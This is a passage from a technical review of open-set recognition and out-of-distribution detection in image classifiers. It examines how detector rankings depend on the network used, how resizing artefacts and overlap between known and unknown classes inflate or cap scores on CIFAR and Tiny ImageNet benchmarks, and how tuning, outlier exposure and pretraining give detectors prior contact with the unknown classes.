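GHOST beats MSP and MLS on all four datasets. KNN is two points better than GHOST on the distant classes and 11 points worse on the closer ones, so the best method would be different if the test included only the distant classes. MLS was better than MSP in most of the CIFAR experiments, but with MAE-H it is worse on every dataset in the table.

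The choice of network produces further exceptions. With DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, MLS and the energy score reach 79 on the distant ImageNet classes and GHOST reaches 77, but GHOST leads on the other three datasets. The paper links this to the features of DenseNet-121, which fit GHOST's assumption that each feature roughly follows a normal distribution within a class less well. A statistical test rejected normality for 8.3% of the distributions in DenseNet-121 and 2.8% in MAE-H. DenseNet-121 was also the least accurate of the four networks in the study, so the cause is uncertain.

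With ConvNeXtV2-H, a modern convolutional network, MSP scores slightly higher than GHOST on Places (83.2 against 82.7), and the two tie on SUN. Both datasets are collections of scenes that contain objects from ImageNet classes, so small differences on them are hard to interpret. GHOST's gains are broad, and largest on NINCO and OpenImage-O, but they do not hold for every pair of datasets and every network.

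NNGuide, which adjusts a classifier's confidence according to how similar an image is to stored training images, is a more extreme case. It led OpenOOD's ImageNet ranking when the GHOST study appeared, but with MAE-H its AUROC on the closer ImageNet classes was 52, barely above the 50 expected by chance. A detector's rank evidently depends partly on the network it was tested with.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, focus on unknown images that a classifier labels with at least 90% confidence. They measure the share of these images that a detector accepts as known, so lower is better. Their method, EGUR-A, combines two kinds of evidence. Local evidence is whether an image lies close to training images of its predicted class, and closer to them than to other classes. Residual evidence is how much of the feature vector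 lies outside the main directions in which known images vary.

They tested EGUR-A on bird species (CUB), aircraft models (FGVC-Aircraft) and the closer ImageNet classes, with a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a large pretrained network. For the birds and the aircraft, the known and unknown classes come from the same dataset. Compared with existing scores at the same rate of rejected known images, EGUR-A accepted the smallest share of confident unknown images on all three datasets. It does less well against simpler versions of itself:

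| Rule | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Residual evidence only | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Fixed rule that requires both kinds | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% |

On each dataset, one of the fixed rules matches or slightly beats EGUR-A, but that rule does much worse on the other dataset. EGUR-A's advantage is that it chooses how much weight to give each kind of evidence, using only known images. It gives local evidence a weight of 0.8 on the birds, 0.6 on the aircraft and 0.2 on ImageNet.

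EGUR-A reaches the low aircraft figure at a threshold that rejects 69.8% of the known aircraft images, and on the birds it rejects 41.1% of the known images. Chen and colleagues call a rival method's 83.7% rejection rate on the aircraft impractical, but their own 69.8% is not much more usable.

The test data may also have influenced the choice of weights. Without a fixed correction towards residual evidence, the rule would have chosen 0.8 for the aircraft, and the share of confident unknown images accepted would have risen from 7.1% to 11.0%. Chen and colleagues justify the correction by citing an "empirical bias" in the uncorrected rule, which is visible only in results on unknown images. They checked the rule on a further dataset of cars, where it again chose 0.8.

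## Checks of the test images and class lists

Many published cross-dataset scores come from a few shared image files with two flaws. Faulty resizing left traces in the pixels that make the unknown images easier to reject, which raises scores. Some images labelled "unknown" show dogs, cats or other known classes, which lowers the score of any detector that correctly accepts them.

### Traces of resizing

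The test images are the cropped and shrunken versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN that Liang and colleagues made in 2017, along with a shrunken version of iSUN, another scene dataset. Any fault in how they were prepared affected the results of everyone who reused them.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found such a fault. The shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images contain visible noise, which they blame on an incorrect resizing procedure. To see how much the noise alone gives away, they built a score that involves no neural network. It starts from the total variation of an image, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

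$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{N}} \|x^{(i)} - x^{(j)}\|^2, \qquad s(x) = \left|\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pixel pairs and $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the training images. Four pixels in a row with the values 10, 12, 14 and 16 have a total variation of 12, while 10, 16, 10 and 16 have 108. An image that is much noisier or much smoother than a typical CIFAR-10 image gets a high score *s*, whatever it shows. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, the score had these AUROCs in per cent:

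| Unknown images | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original shrunken file | 95.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet, original shrunken file | 90.53 |
| SVHN | 85.88 |
| LSUN, rebuilt | 44.13 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt | 52.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14 |

On the shrunken LSUN file, this simple statistic does as well as the softmax baseline that Liang and colleagues reported for a trained DenseNet (95.4). Some datasets, such as SVHN, are easy to tell from CIFAR-10 by smoothness alone, even though nobody has reported a resizing fault in them.

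The rebuilt sets, which Tack and colleagues call LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), use the standard resizing function of the machine-learning library PyTorch. LSUN (FIX) has 1,000 images from each of the ten scene classes. ImageNet (FIX) has 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, excluding airliners, ambulances, parking meters and schooners to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10. The smoothness score performs close to chance on both sets.

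The CSI paper also compares the same detectors on the original and rebuilt files. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset. CSI, the paper's own method, trains a network to tell each image from other images and from rotated copies of itself.

| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, rebuilt | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, MSP | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
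| CSI with class labels, averaged over rotations | 97.7 | 93.5 | 97.6 | 94.0 |
| CSI without class labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Predicting an image's rotation, no class labels | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |

Every score is lower on the rebuilt files, by 0.9 to 11.5 points. The plain classifier loses little, but the rotation method falls from 2.2 points ahead of it on the original ImageNet file to 4.2 points behind on the rebuilt one. The labelled version of CSI leads the plain classifier by 6.0 points on the rebuilt LSUN file, down from 7.0 on the original, and by 6.6 on ImageNet, down from 9.3, so most of its advantage is not an artifact of the original files.

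ODIN's advantage over MSP may not hold on the rebuilt files. With a DenseNet, Liang and colleagues reported that ODIN beat MSP by 3.8 points on shrunken LSUN (99.2 against 95.4) and by 4.4 on shrunken Tiny ImageNet (98.5 against 94.1). *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Cho, Seol and Lee, 2021) lists both scores for a ResNet-34 on the rebuilt files, and there ODIN trails MSP by 1.1 points on LSUN and 0.3 on ImageNet. The networks differ, and the tuning may too, since Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings separately for each unknown dataset, using 1,000 of its images.

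The comparison with the largest gap is also the least controlled. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) measured an AUROC of 51.76 for the Mahalanobis detector on a rebuilt LSUN set. The published figure was 98.2, with CIFAR-100 known and the original LSUN file unknown, so they dropped the detector from their study. However, their network learned only 40 of the 100 classes, and Cho and colleagues list the same type of detector at 87.9 on LSUN (FIX) with CIFAR-10 known. Artefacts probably inflated the 98.2, but something else must have contributed to the fall to near chance.

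### One set of photographs, four ways of shrinking it

The rebuilt sets contain different photographs from the original files, and ImageNet (FIX) has 26 classes while Tiny ImageNet has 200, so some of the drop in scores could come from the photographs rather than the resizing. Anirudh and Thiagarajan ruled this out in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN test images with four interpolation methods.

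Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies a single source pixel for each output pixel. Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels wide to 32 this way keeps only one pixel in 64, and neighbouring output pixels come from points eight pixels apart. Fine detail turns into abrupt jumps, an effect called aliasing. The other three methods (bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos) compute each output pixel as a weighted average of many source pixels, which smooths out these jumps. Anirudh and Thiagarajan consider the nearest-neighbour version the most similar to the original shrunken LSUN file.

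They tested a ResNet-34 with several detectors. The Gram-matrix detector measures how far the activations inside the network deviate from those on training images. AMP, their own method, makes several predictions for each image, each relative to a random training image, and lowers its confidence when the predictions disagree. These are some of the AUROCs in per cent:

| Known dataset | Detector | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
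|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 94.0 | 91.6 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 99.2 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 83.8 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 89.3 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 94.4 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 90.5 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 82.7 |

The photographs, the classes and the networks are the same in every column, so the differences come from the interpolation alone. With CIFAR-10 known, the Gram-matrix detector is the best of the three on nearest-neighbour images and the worst on all the others. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, it accepts 1.8% of the nearest-neighbour images and 46.2% of the bilinear ones. With CIFAR-100 known, the energy score beats MSP by 5.5 points on nearest-neighbour images and trails it by 4.7 on bilinear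 ones. Testing only on the nearest-neighbour images would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about both detectors.

AMP, which the paper proposes, is the best of the listed detectors on every smoothly shrunken version, but the reversals among the other detectors do not depend on AMP.

### Dataset fingerprints

The smoothness score is near chance on the rebuilt files, but a neural network may find other statistics that tell the datasets apart. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, tested how well networks can name the dataset an image came from. They used three large collections of web photographs (YFCC, CC and DataComp), whose images typically differ in size, and resized all the images to 224×224 pixels. Three networks named the right collection for 84% to 87% of the images, against 33% by chance. In an earlier study, 20 human experts scored 45.4% on the same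 task.

To isolate the effect of resizing, each photograph was shrunk to 224×224, enlarged to its original size and subtracted from the original, leaving only the detail lost in resizing. Networks trained on these residual images alone reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly better than on the photographs. The residual images may still contain the outlines of objects, so this test may not remove the content completely.

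Researchers gave the trained networks 1,000 synthetic images, random textures that depicted nothing. The networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the 100×100-pixel textures to DataComp, which has the most images of about that size, and between 49% and 57% of the 640×640 textures to CC, which has the most images of that size. Shrinking all photographs to 112×112 before enlarging them to 224×224 reduced accuracy on real photographs to between 68% and 72%.

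These results concern web collections, not CIFAR, and the networks were trained on dataset labels, which an ordinary open-set classifier is not given. Saleknia and Sabokrou also used DINOv2 features to compare photographs with artificially sharpened copies of themselves. A linear classifier trained on those features told the two versions apart 76.6% of the time, but grouping the features without labels gave 50.0%, no better than chance. The features contain a trace of the processing, and whether it affects a detector depends on how the detector uses them.

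### Known classes among the unknown images

Several Tiny ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR-10 classes. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists three kinds of cat (tabby, Egyptian and Persian) and six breeds of dog, including the golden retriever, the Chihuahua and the German shepherd. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels a golden retriever "dog" is right, but the usual test counts this as an error.

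They first marked every test class that matches a known class, then searched the remaining classes for individual photographs that show a known object. They found that 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images (12.1%) show CIFAR-10 classes, although their introduction says about 15%. The nine cat and dog classes, with 50 images each, account for about 450 of these.

The overlap puts a ceiling on the score of a detector that judges by class alone. Let *q* be the share of supposedly unknown images that show a known class. Such a detector scores these images like any other image of a known class, so a CIFAR-10 image beats them in half of the pairs. If it separates all the truly unknown images perfectly,

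$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = (1-q) \times 1 + q \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

The table applies this to the counts of Yang and colleagues.

| Known dataset | Unknown dataset | Images | Of these, known classes | Share | Highest AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 12.1% | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 3.6% | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 99.99 |
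| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 2,502 | 25.0% | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 10,000 | 2,429 | 24.3% | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 36,500 | 2,727 | 7.5% | 96.3 |

The overlap in Tiny ImageNet also lowers an imperfect detector's AUROC. If the AUROC is 95.0 against truly unknown images, it falls to 0.879 × 95.0 + 0.121 × 50, or 89.6.

A detector can exceed the ceiling only by giving CIFAR-10 dogs higher scores than Tiny ImageNet dogs, so its scores must depend on something other than the class. Several published scores exceed the ceiling. ODIN's 98.5 on the shrunken Tiny ImageNet file is 4.5 points above the ceiling for CIFAR-10. If the file has the same share of overlapping images, ODIN must have scored the CIFAR-10 image higher in at least 88% of pairs of a CIFAR-10 image and a Tiny ImageNet image of a known class. With CIFAR-100 known, ODIN reached 90.7 on the same file and 91.5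 on shrunken LSUN, both above their ceilings. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) reports 99.7 for CIFAR-10 against shrunken Tiny ImageNet, which would require scoring the CIFAR-10 image higher in at least 97% of those pairs.

Yang and colleagues took near-perfect scores like these as a sign that detectors exploit low-level differences between the datasets. They moved the overlapping images to the known side of the test, so that a detector had to accept them, and retested three released detectors. ODIN's AUROC fell from 99.8 to 88.8, and the share of unknown images it accepted at the 95% threshold rose from 0.46% to 55.0%. The AUROCs of the other two detectors fell from 99.5 to 90.4 and from 99.9 to 88.9.

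Moving the images is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The original CIFAR-10 images still make up 89.2% of the known images in the new test. If they outscored the unknown images as reliably as before, a detector that could not tell the moved images from the rest of Tiny ImageNet would score about 94.4. To reach 88.8, ODIN would have had to rank nearly all the moved images last. The pixels probably changed as well, since Anirudh and Thiagarajan say that the new benchmark also removes resizing artefacts. If so, the 11-point drop combines both corrections, and the published figures do not separate them.

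Later benchmarks mostly delete the overlapping images. *OpenOOD* (2022) removes the same 1,207 images from Tiny ImageNet when CIFAR-10 is known and 2,502 when CIFAR-100 is. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows this protocol and also removes the overlap with Places365. Deletion makes a score of 100 possible again, but it is a weaker check than moving the images, because a detector that rejects everything from the other dataset also scores 100. On ImageNet, *In or Out?* (2023) reports that many detectors work better than previously thought once the unknown test images no longer include known classes.

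Kim and colleagues compared class names using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They removed 42 of the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes (21%) because each matches or falls under a CIFAR-100 class, as bullet trains fall under "train" and school buses under "bus". Yang and colleagues, who also searched individual photographs, counted a similar share, 25% of images. The two groups disagree about LSUN. Kim and colleagues found no overlap with CIFAR-100, although both datasets have a class called "bridge" and LSUN's bedrooms contain beds, another CIFAR-100 class.

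### Near matches between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Yang and colleagues treat the classes of CIFAR-100 as entirely separate from those of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has no cats, dogs, horses, ships or airplanes, but it does have buses, streetcars and pickup trucks. The makers of CIFAR-10 kept pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck", so a pickup truck is formally unknown, but a classifier can learn this rule only from the absence of examples. If a detector accepts all pickup trucks as trucks, the ceiling formula gives a loss of half a point when all 100 classes serve as unknowns and five points when only ten do.

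Leopards, lions and wolves resemble cats and dogs but are new classes, so they make the test of open-set recognition harder but still legitimate. A golden retriever labelled unknown does not, because it is a dog. Cho and colleagues examined the unknown images that their CIFAR-10 model accepted with high confidence and found, for example, a bear that the model had classified as a dog. They also found a few mislabelled images in the dataset itself.

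In their usual form, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 avoid the vehicle problem because only the known classes include vehicles. *LoD* (2025) instead describes drawing four known classes at random from CIFAR-10 and random "non-overlapping" unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Read strictly, "non-overlapping" excludes nothing, since the two datasets share no class. Cats could then be known and lions unknown, or trucks known and pickup trucks unknown, and the scores would not be comparable with those from the usual form.

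### Results that rest on the flawed files

The macro-F1 record since 2018 depends entirely on the four Tiny ImageNet and LSUN files, and the cross-dataset gain of CSSR depends partly on them. Overlap limits macro-F1 as well. If the 1,207 overlapping images are spread evenly over the ten known classes, a classifier that names every image correctly has a precision of 0.89 on each known class, an F1 of 0.94 on every class, known or unknown, and a macro-F1 of 94.2 per cent. Sun and Dong report 95.9 for IT-OSR-TransP on shrunken Tiny ImageNet, which is above this limit. Their method learns from the unlabelled test images, so it could have learned the difference between the two sources, although an uneven spread of the overlapping images would also raise the limit somewhat.

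Six of the 16 pairs in the study by Tajwar and colleagues use the Tiny ImageNet or LSUN files. Artefacts raise the Tiny ImageNet scores and class overlap lowers them, so nobody can tell from the published averages whether the Mahalanobis score of 93.1 with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset is too high or too low. Wang and colleagues include cropped LSUN, shrunken LSUN and iSUN among their six foreign datasets, so half of the datasets in the average that ranked GODIN first come from the same source.

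Cropping involves no interpolation, but the cropped files are not neutral either. Liang and colleagues found that the cropped sets tended to be statistically further from CIFAR-100 than the shrunken ones, probably because a small patch shows only local texture. Kim and colleagues note that the official 64×64 Tiny ImageNet images already contain resizing noise, which a cropped patch would keep.

In the TinyImageNet 20/180 test, the known and unknown images both have the same noise, so it does not help a detector tell them apart. CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 and the six-against-four test on CIFAR-10 use none of the resized files.

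## Detectors that met similar images or classes before the test

An open-set test should show how a classifier treats classes that are new to it, but a detector can be exposed to the unknown classes, or to similar images, before the test. Researchers may tune its settings on unknown images, train it on extra images from outside the known classes, or build it on a network pretrained on millions of web photographs.

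### Settings chosen on the unknown images

Besides the temperature *T*, ODIN has a noise level ε, the amount by which it shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the network's top softmax probability. Tajwar and colleagues held both settings fixed in their main comparison. In a second round they tried 44 combinations on each dataset pair and kept the one with the highest AUROC on that pair. These are the best settings, with the temperature first and the noise level second:

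| Known | Unknown | All training data | A tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 10, 0 | 10, 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10, 0 | 100, 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 1, 0.005 | 1, 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 1, 0.001 | 10, 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 1, 0.001 | 10, 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 1000, 0 | 10, 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 10, 0.01 | 10, 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 1000, 0 | 1000, 0 |
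| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 10, 0.005 | 100, 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 10, 0.005 | 10, 0.01 |

A CIFAR-100 classifier detects CIFAR-10 photographs best with no noise and house numbers best with a good deal of it. Someone who does not know which unknown images will arrive cannot choose the noise level this way. The table may overstate the problem, because the AUROC might hardly change between neighbouring settings, and Tajwar and colleagues add that another run could give different best settings.

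Tuning also changed the rankings. With all the training data, the distance score POD, which has no such settings, beat the untuned ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs but the tuned ODIN on only eight. With a tenth of the data, tuning raised ODIN's wins over POD from 13 pairs to all 16. The published count has MSP ahead of the tuned ODIN on two pairs, which looks wrong because the 44 combinations include a temperature of 1 with no noise. That setting is MSP itself, so the tuned ODIN cannot score below MSP on the same network.

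*OpenOOD v1.5* allows tuning, but only on images kept separate from the test. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the unknown images used for tuning are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, ODIN tuned this way scores below MSP by 5.2 points on the near group of unknown datasets and by 2.8 points on the far group. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset, it scores 1.5 points above MSP on the far group. The near group also contains Tiny ImageNet images, so detectors are still tuned on images similar in style to one of the test datasets, though not on its test classes.

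### OpenGAN and the rotation over four datasets

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, made the choice of tuning images the centre of their method. They train a small network *D*, the discriminator, to output the probability that an image belongs to a known class. A second network *G*, the generator, turns random numbers *z* into fake unknown examples that are meant to fool *D*:

$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}[\log(1 - D(x))] + \lambda_G \, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

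In the best version, *x* is the feature vector that an ordinary classifier computes for an image. The middle term uses real unknown images. Setting $\lambda_o$ to zero gives OpenGAN-0, which trains without them.

OpenGAN-0 still needs real unknown images to select its discriminator. A perfect generator would produce examples that look exactly like known ones, which would make the discriminator useless for rejection, so the best discriminator appears partway through training. Kong and Ramanan found that how well a discriminator detected fakes did not predict how well it detected real unknown images. They therefore save the discriminator after each epoch and keep the one that works best on a validation set of real unknown images.

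To find out whether this choice carries over to other unknowns, they trained a classifier on all 200 Tiny ImageNet classes and took the unknown images from four datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes (street scenes filmed from a car). Each dataset in turn supplied the unknown images for training or selection, and all four then served as tests, which gives 16 scores per method. In four of the 16, the tuning and test images come from the same dataset, and the published averages include them. Leaving them out gives the last two columns of this table, with AUROCs in per cent:

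| Method | Real unknown images used for | Mean of all 16 | Mean of the 12 with different datasets | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-or-unknown classifier on pixels | training | 63.4 | 51.2 | 10.0 |
| Known-or-unknown classifier on features | training | 91.8 | 89.3 | 69.9 |
| OpenGAN-0 on features | selection | 98.4 | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| OpenGAN on features | training | 98.4 | 98.0 | 96.7 |

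The pixel classifier scores 99.9 when tested on the dataset it trained on and averages no better than chance on the others. After training on MNIST digits, it scores 11.3 on Cityscapes, which means it usually rates street scenes as more likely to be known than the known images themselves. Excluding results where the tuning and test datasets match lowers OpenGAN's average by only 0.4 points. On each test dataset, its standard deviation over the four choices of tuning dataset is between 1.1 and 1.4 points. This is good evidence that OpenGAN's selection step does not require images from the test dataset. MSP, which needs no tuning, averages 75.4.

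However, all four foreign datasets differ from Tiny ImageNet in their source as well as their classes, and Kong and Ramanan blurred the CIFAR-10 images by enlarging them from 32×32 to 64×64 pixels. Cats and dogs, which make up a fifth of CIFAR-10, also appear in Tiny ImageNet. If all those images counted as known, a detector that judged by class alone could score at most 90, but OpenGAN scores at least 97.3 against CIFAR-10. The true limit is higher because some of the dogs belong to breeds that Tiny ImageNet lacks, but the score still suggests that the detector responds partly to the source of the images.

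OpenGAN-0 scored 97.3 on the six-against-four split of CIFAR-10 and 90.7 on the TinyImageNet 20/180 test, both far above the published record of the time. In these same-dataset tests, Kong and Ramanan chose the discriminator on the same validation images that supplied the score, so the choice drew on the test's own unknown classes. *OpenOOD v1.5*, which uses separate classes for tuning, reports much lower scores for OpenGAN with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset: 53.7 on the near group and 54.6 on the far group, with standard deviations of 7.7 and 15.5 over three runs. The selection rule alone does not convincingly explain so large a drop, given how well selection carried over in the rotation. A difference in implementation may also have contributed.

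### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure puts the contact into training. The network sees two streams of images, the known classes with their labels and an auxiliary collection without any. As *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the loss, known images contribute the usual cross-entropy, and auxiliary images contribute the cross-entropy between the softmax output and a uniform distribution over the *K* known classes:

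$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[-\log p_y(x)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)\Big]$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and λ sets the weight of the auxiliary images. With four known classes, a photograph that gets the probabilities 0.55, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12 contributes about 1.60 to the second term. The minimum is 1.39, which the network reaches when it gives each class 0.25. Training therefore flattens the output for auxiliary images, and the hope is that unfamiliar images in the test will get flat outputs too.

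Wang and colleagues took 300,000 auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection of 32×32 pictures, after removing the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Places and LSUN. They later repeated the training with photographs from YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. The scores are AUROCs of MLS with a ResNet-18:

| Test | Ordinary training | Auxiliary images from Tiny Images | Auxiliary images from YFCC |
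|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six foreign datasets | 94.38 | 98.58 | 97.55 |
| Textures | 91.54 | 98.82 | 99.50 |
| LSUN, resized | 96.13 | 98.53 | 94.46 |
| Six against four | 92.54 | 96.28 | 90.36 |
| CIFAR+10 | 95.62 | 99.32 | 93.47 |
| CIFAR+50 | 91.81 | 98.72 | 89.25 |
| TinyImageNet 20/180 | 81.31 | 80.19 | 81.44 |

Outlier exposure with Tiny Images removes three quarters of the remaining error on the foreign datasets and even more on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50. When the same loss uses YFCC photographs instead, the classifier does worse than it does with ordinary training on all three tests that use only CIFAR images.

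The likely reason is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. The auxiliary images share no class with the unknown images of CIFAR+50, but they come from the same collection, have the same format, and probably include many similar classes. Tiny ImageNet comes from elsewhere, and outlier exposure did not improve results on it with either auxiliary collection.

Larger tests confirm that the choice of images matters. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, and scored them on ten test sets, eight with new classes and two with known ImageNet classes in an altered style. Some of the results for MLS follow:

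| Test | Ordinary training | Auxiliary images from Places | Auxiliary images from YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, distant classes | 80.28 | 82.42 | 79.37 |
| ImageNet, closer classes | 75.05 | 75.58 | 72.55 |
| Birds, harder classes | 79.33 | 73.83 | 70.28 |
| Aircraft, harder classes | 82.55 | 79.19 | 66.63 |
| Published overall average | 82.71 | 78.88 | 71.51 |
| Average of the ten listed scores | 82.71 | 79.06 | 73.97 |

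The last two rows should agree, but they do so only for ordinary training, so the drop with YFCC photographs is closer to nine points than eleven. Places photographs helped slightly on both sets of new ImageNet classes, but the overall average fell because of the other tests.

### Does overlap explain the gain?

Wang and colleagues argue that outlier exposure works when the auxiliary images lie close to the unknown test images. For each test image, they found the nearest auxiliary images in feature space, then averaged the distances over the whole test set. AUROC fell as this distance grew in both the small and large tests, and a second measure of distance gave the same trend. They also searched the known and auxiliary images for the nearest neighbours of individual test images. For test images from Textures and Places365, these neighbours were auxiliary images, but for the altered ImageNet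 images they often were not.

A correlation across test sets could have other causes. Changing the auxiliary set while keeping the known classes, the network and the tests the same gives stronger evidence. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a similar experiment, in which networks were trained on CIFAR-100 with one of three auxiliary sets and then tested with Tiny ImageNet as the unknown dataset. Artificial images made to resemble CIFAR-100 helped most, followed by photographs from a CIFAR dataset and then SVHN house numbers.

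Closeness to the test images cannot be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues also applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-100 classifier, apparently with the same auxiliary images, and tested it on the same six foreign datasets. It averaged 79.64, compared with 79.75 for ordinary training. Scores rose nine points on both SVHN and Textures but fell eight on resized LSUN. If the auxiliary and test images are the same in both experiments, the distances between the raw images are too, so the known classes must also matter. Training settings matter as well. With the original settings for outlier exposure, the CIFAR-10 classifier averaged only 87.99 on the foreign datasets, below the well-trained plain network, but still reached 98.20 on CIFAR+50.

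A comparison may still be unfair after shared classes are removed. *OpenOOD v1.5* requires auxiliary images to come from classes outside the test, and reports that its first version broke this rule, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. For the CIFAR benchmarks, it uses 597 ImageNet classes that appear in no test set. With these images, outlier exposure beats MSP on the near group by 6.8 points when CIFAR-10 is the known dataset and by 8.0 points when CIFAR-100 is. On a 200-class ImageNet benchmark, it beats MSP by 1.5 points on the near group but trails it by 1.1 points on the far group.

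Tiny ImageNet, which is half of the near group, comes from ImageNet, as do the auxiliary images used in outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100 known, outlier exposure averages 88.3 on the near group. The other half of the group is CIFAR-10, on which Vaze and colleagues reached 77.7 with MLS. If outlier exposure left that score about the same, the Tiny ImageNet score would be about 98.9 (2 × 88.3 − 77.7), and nearly all the gain would come from the dataset that shares its source with the auxiliary images. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) omits outlier exposure from its near-group comparison as unfair because of this shared source.

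### Networks pretrained on the unknown classes

Many detectors now start from a network pretrained on a large collection that often contains the classes used as unknowns in the test. The unknown classes in the closer ImageNet test come from the full ImageNet database, so a vision transformer trained to classify that whole database has already been taught to recognise them. Every CIFAR-100 class likewise has a counterpart in the training images of a standard ImageNet network.

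Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023), in *LORD*, trained a classifier on the features of an ImageNet network that they had fine-tuned on 60 CIFAR-100 classes. They argue that the test remains open because the image resolutions differ, fine-tuning makes a network forget, and the final classifier never sees ImageNet. The last point is true, but the classifier's input features come from a network that was trained on ImageNet. A network that learned to tell porcupines from trucks already places them in different regions of feature space, and the classifier inherits that separation. They do not measure how much of it fine-tuning erases.

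Language models extend this kind of contact to the names of classes. Qu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *LMC*, combine four ready-made models and train nothing. ChatGPT lists further classes that share visual features with the known ones, and DALL-E draws pictures of every class on the extended list. CLIP then compares the test image with the class names, and DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, compares it with the pictures. Each comparison gives softmax probabilities over the extended list, and the "known" score is the largest weighted average among the known classes:

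$$S(x) = \max_{y \in C} \big[\, 0.6 \, p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x) + 0.4 \, p_{\text{DINO}}(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The extra names lower the score of unknown images by taking probability away from the known classes. With four vehicle classes, the porcupine image from the softmax example had a top probability of 0.55. Adding the name "hedgehog" with a logit of 4.0 cuts that probability to 0.11.

| Method | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet 20/180 |
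|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained plain classifier, MLS | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| CLIP and DINOv2, known names only | 96.5 | 95.1 | 83.5 |
| ZOC, CLIP with generated class names | 97.8 | 97.6 | 84.6 |
| LMC | 98.9 | 98.5 | 86.7 |

On the two CIFAR tests, web-scale pretraining alone did not beat the small network that Vaze and colleagues trained from scratch, and the gain came from the additional classes.

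ChatGPT may have named the test's unknown classes. Qu and colleagues checked this on Tiny ImageNet, where ChatGPT's list included at most six of the 180 unknown classes in a split. LMC scored 93.1 on those classes, 9.6 points above the version without extra names, and 86.5 on the rest, a gain of 2.9. Naming the exact class therefore helped much more than naming something similar, but there were too few exact matches to explain the overall result. Qu and colleagues did not check CIFAR+10 or CIFAR+50, whose unknown classes include common animals that a language model might well list.

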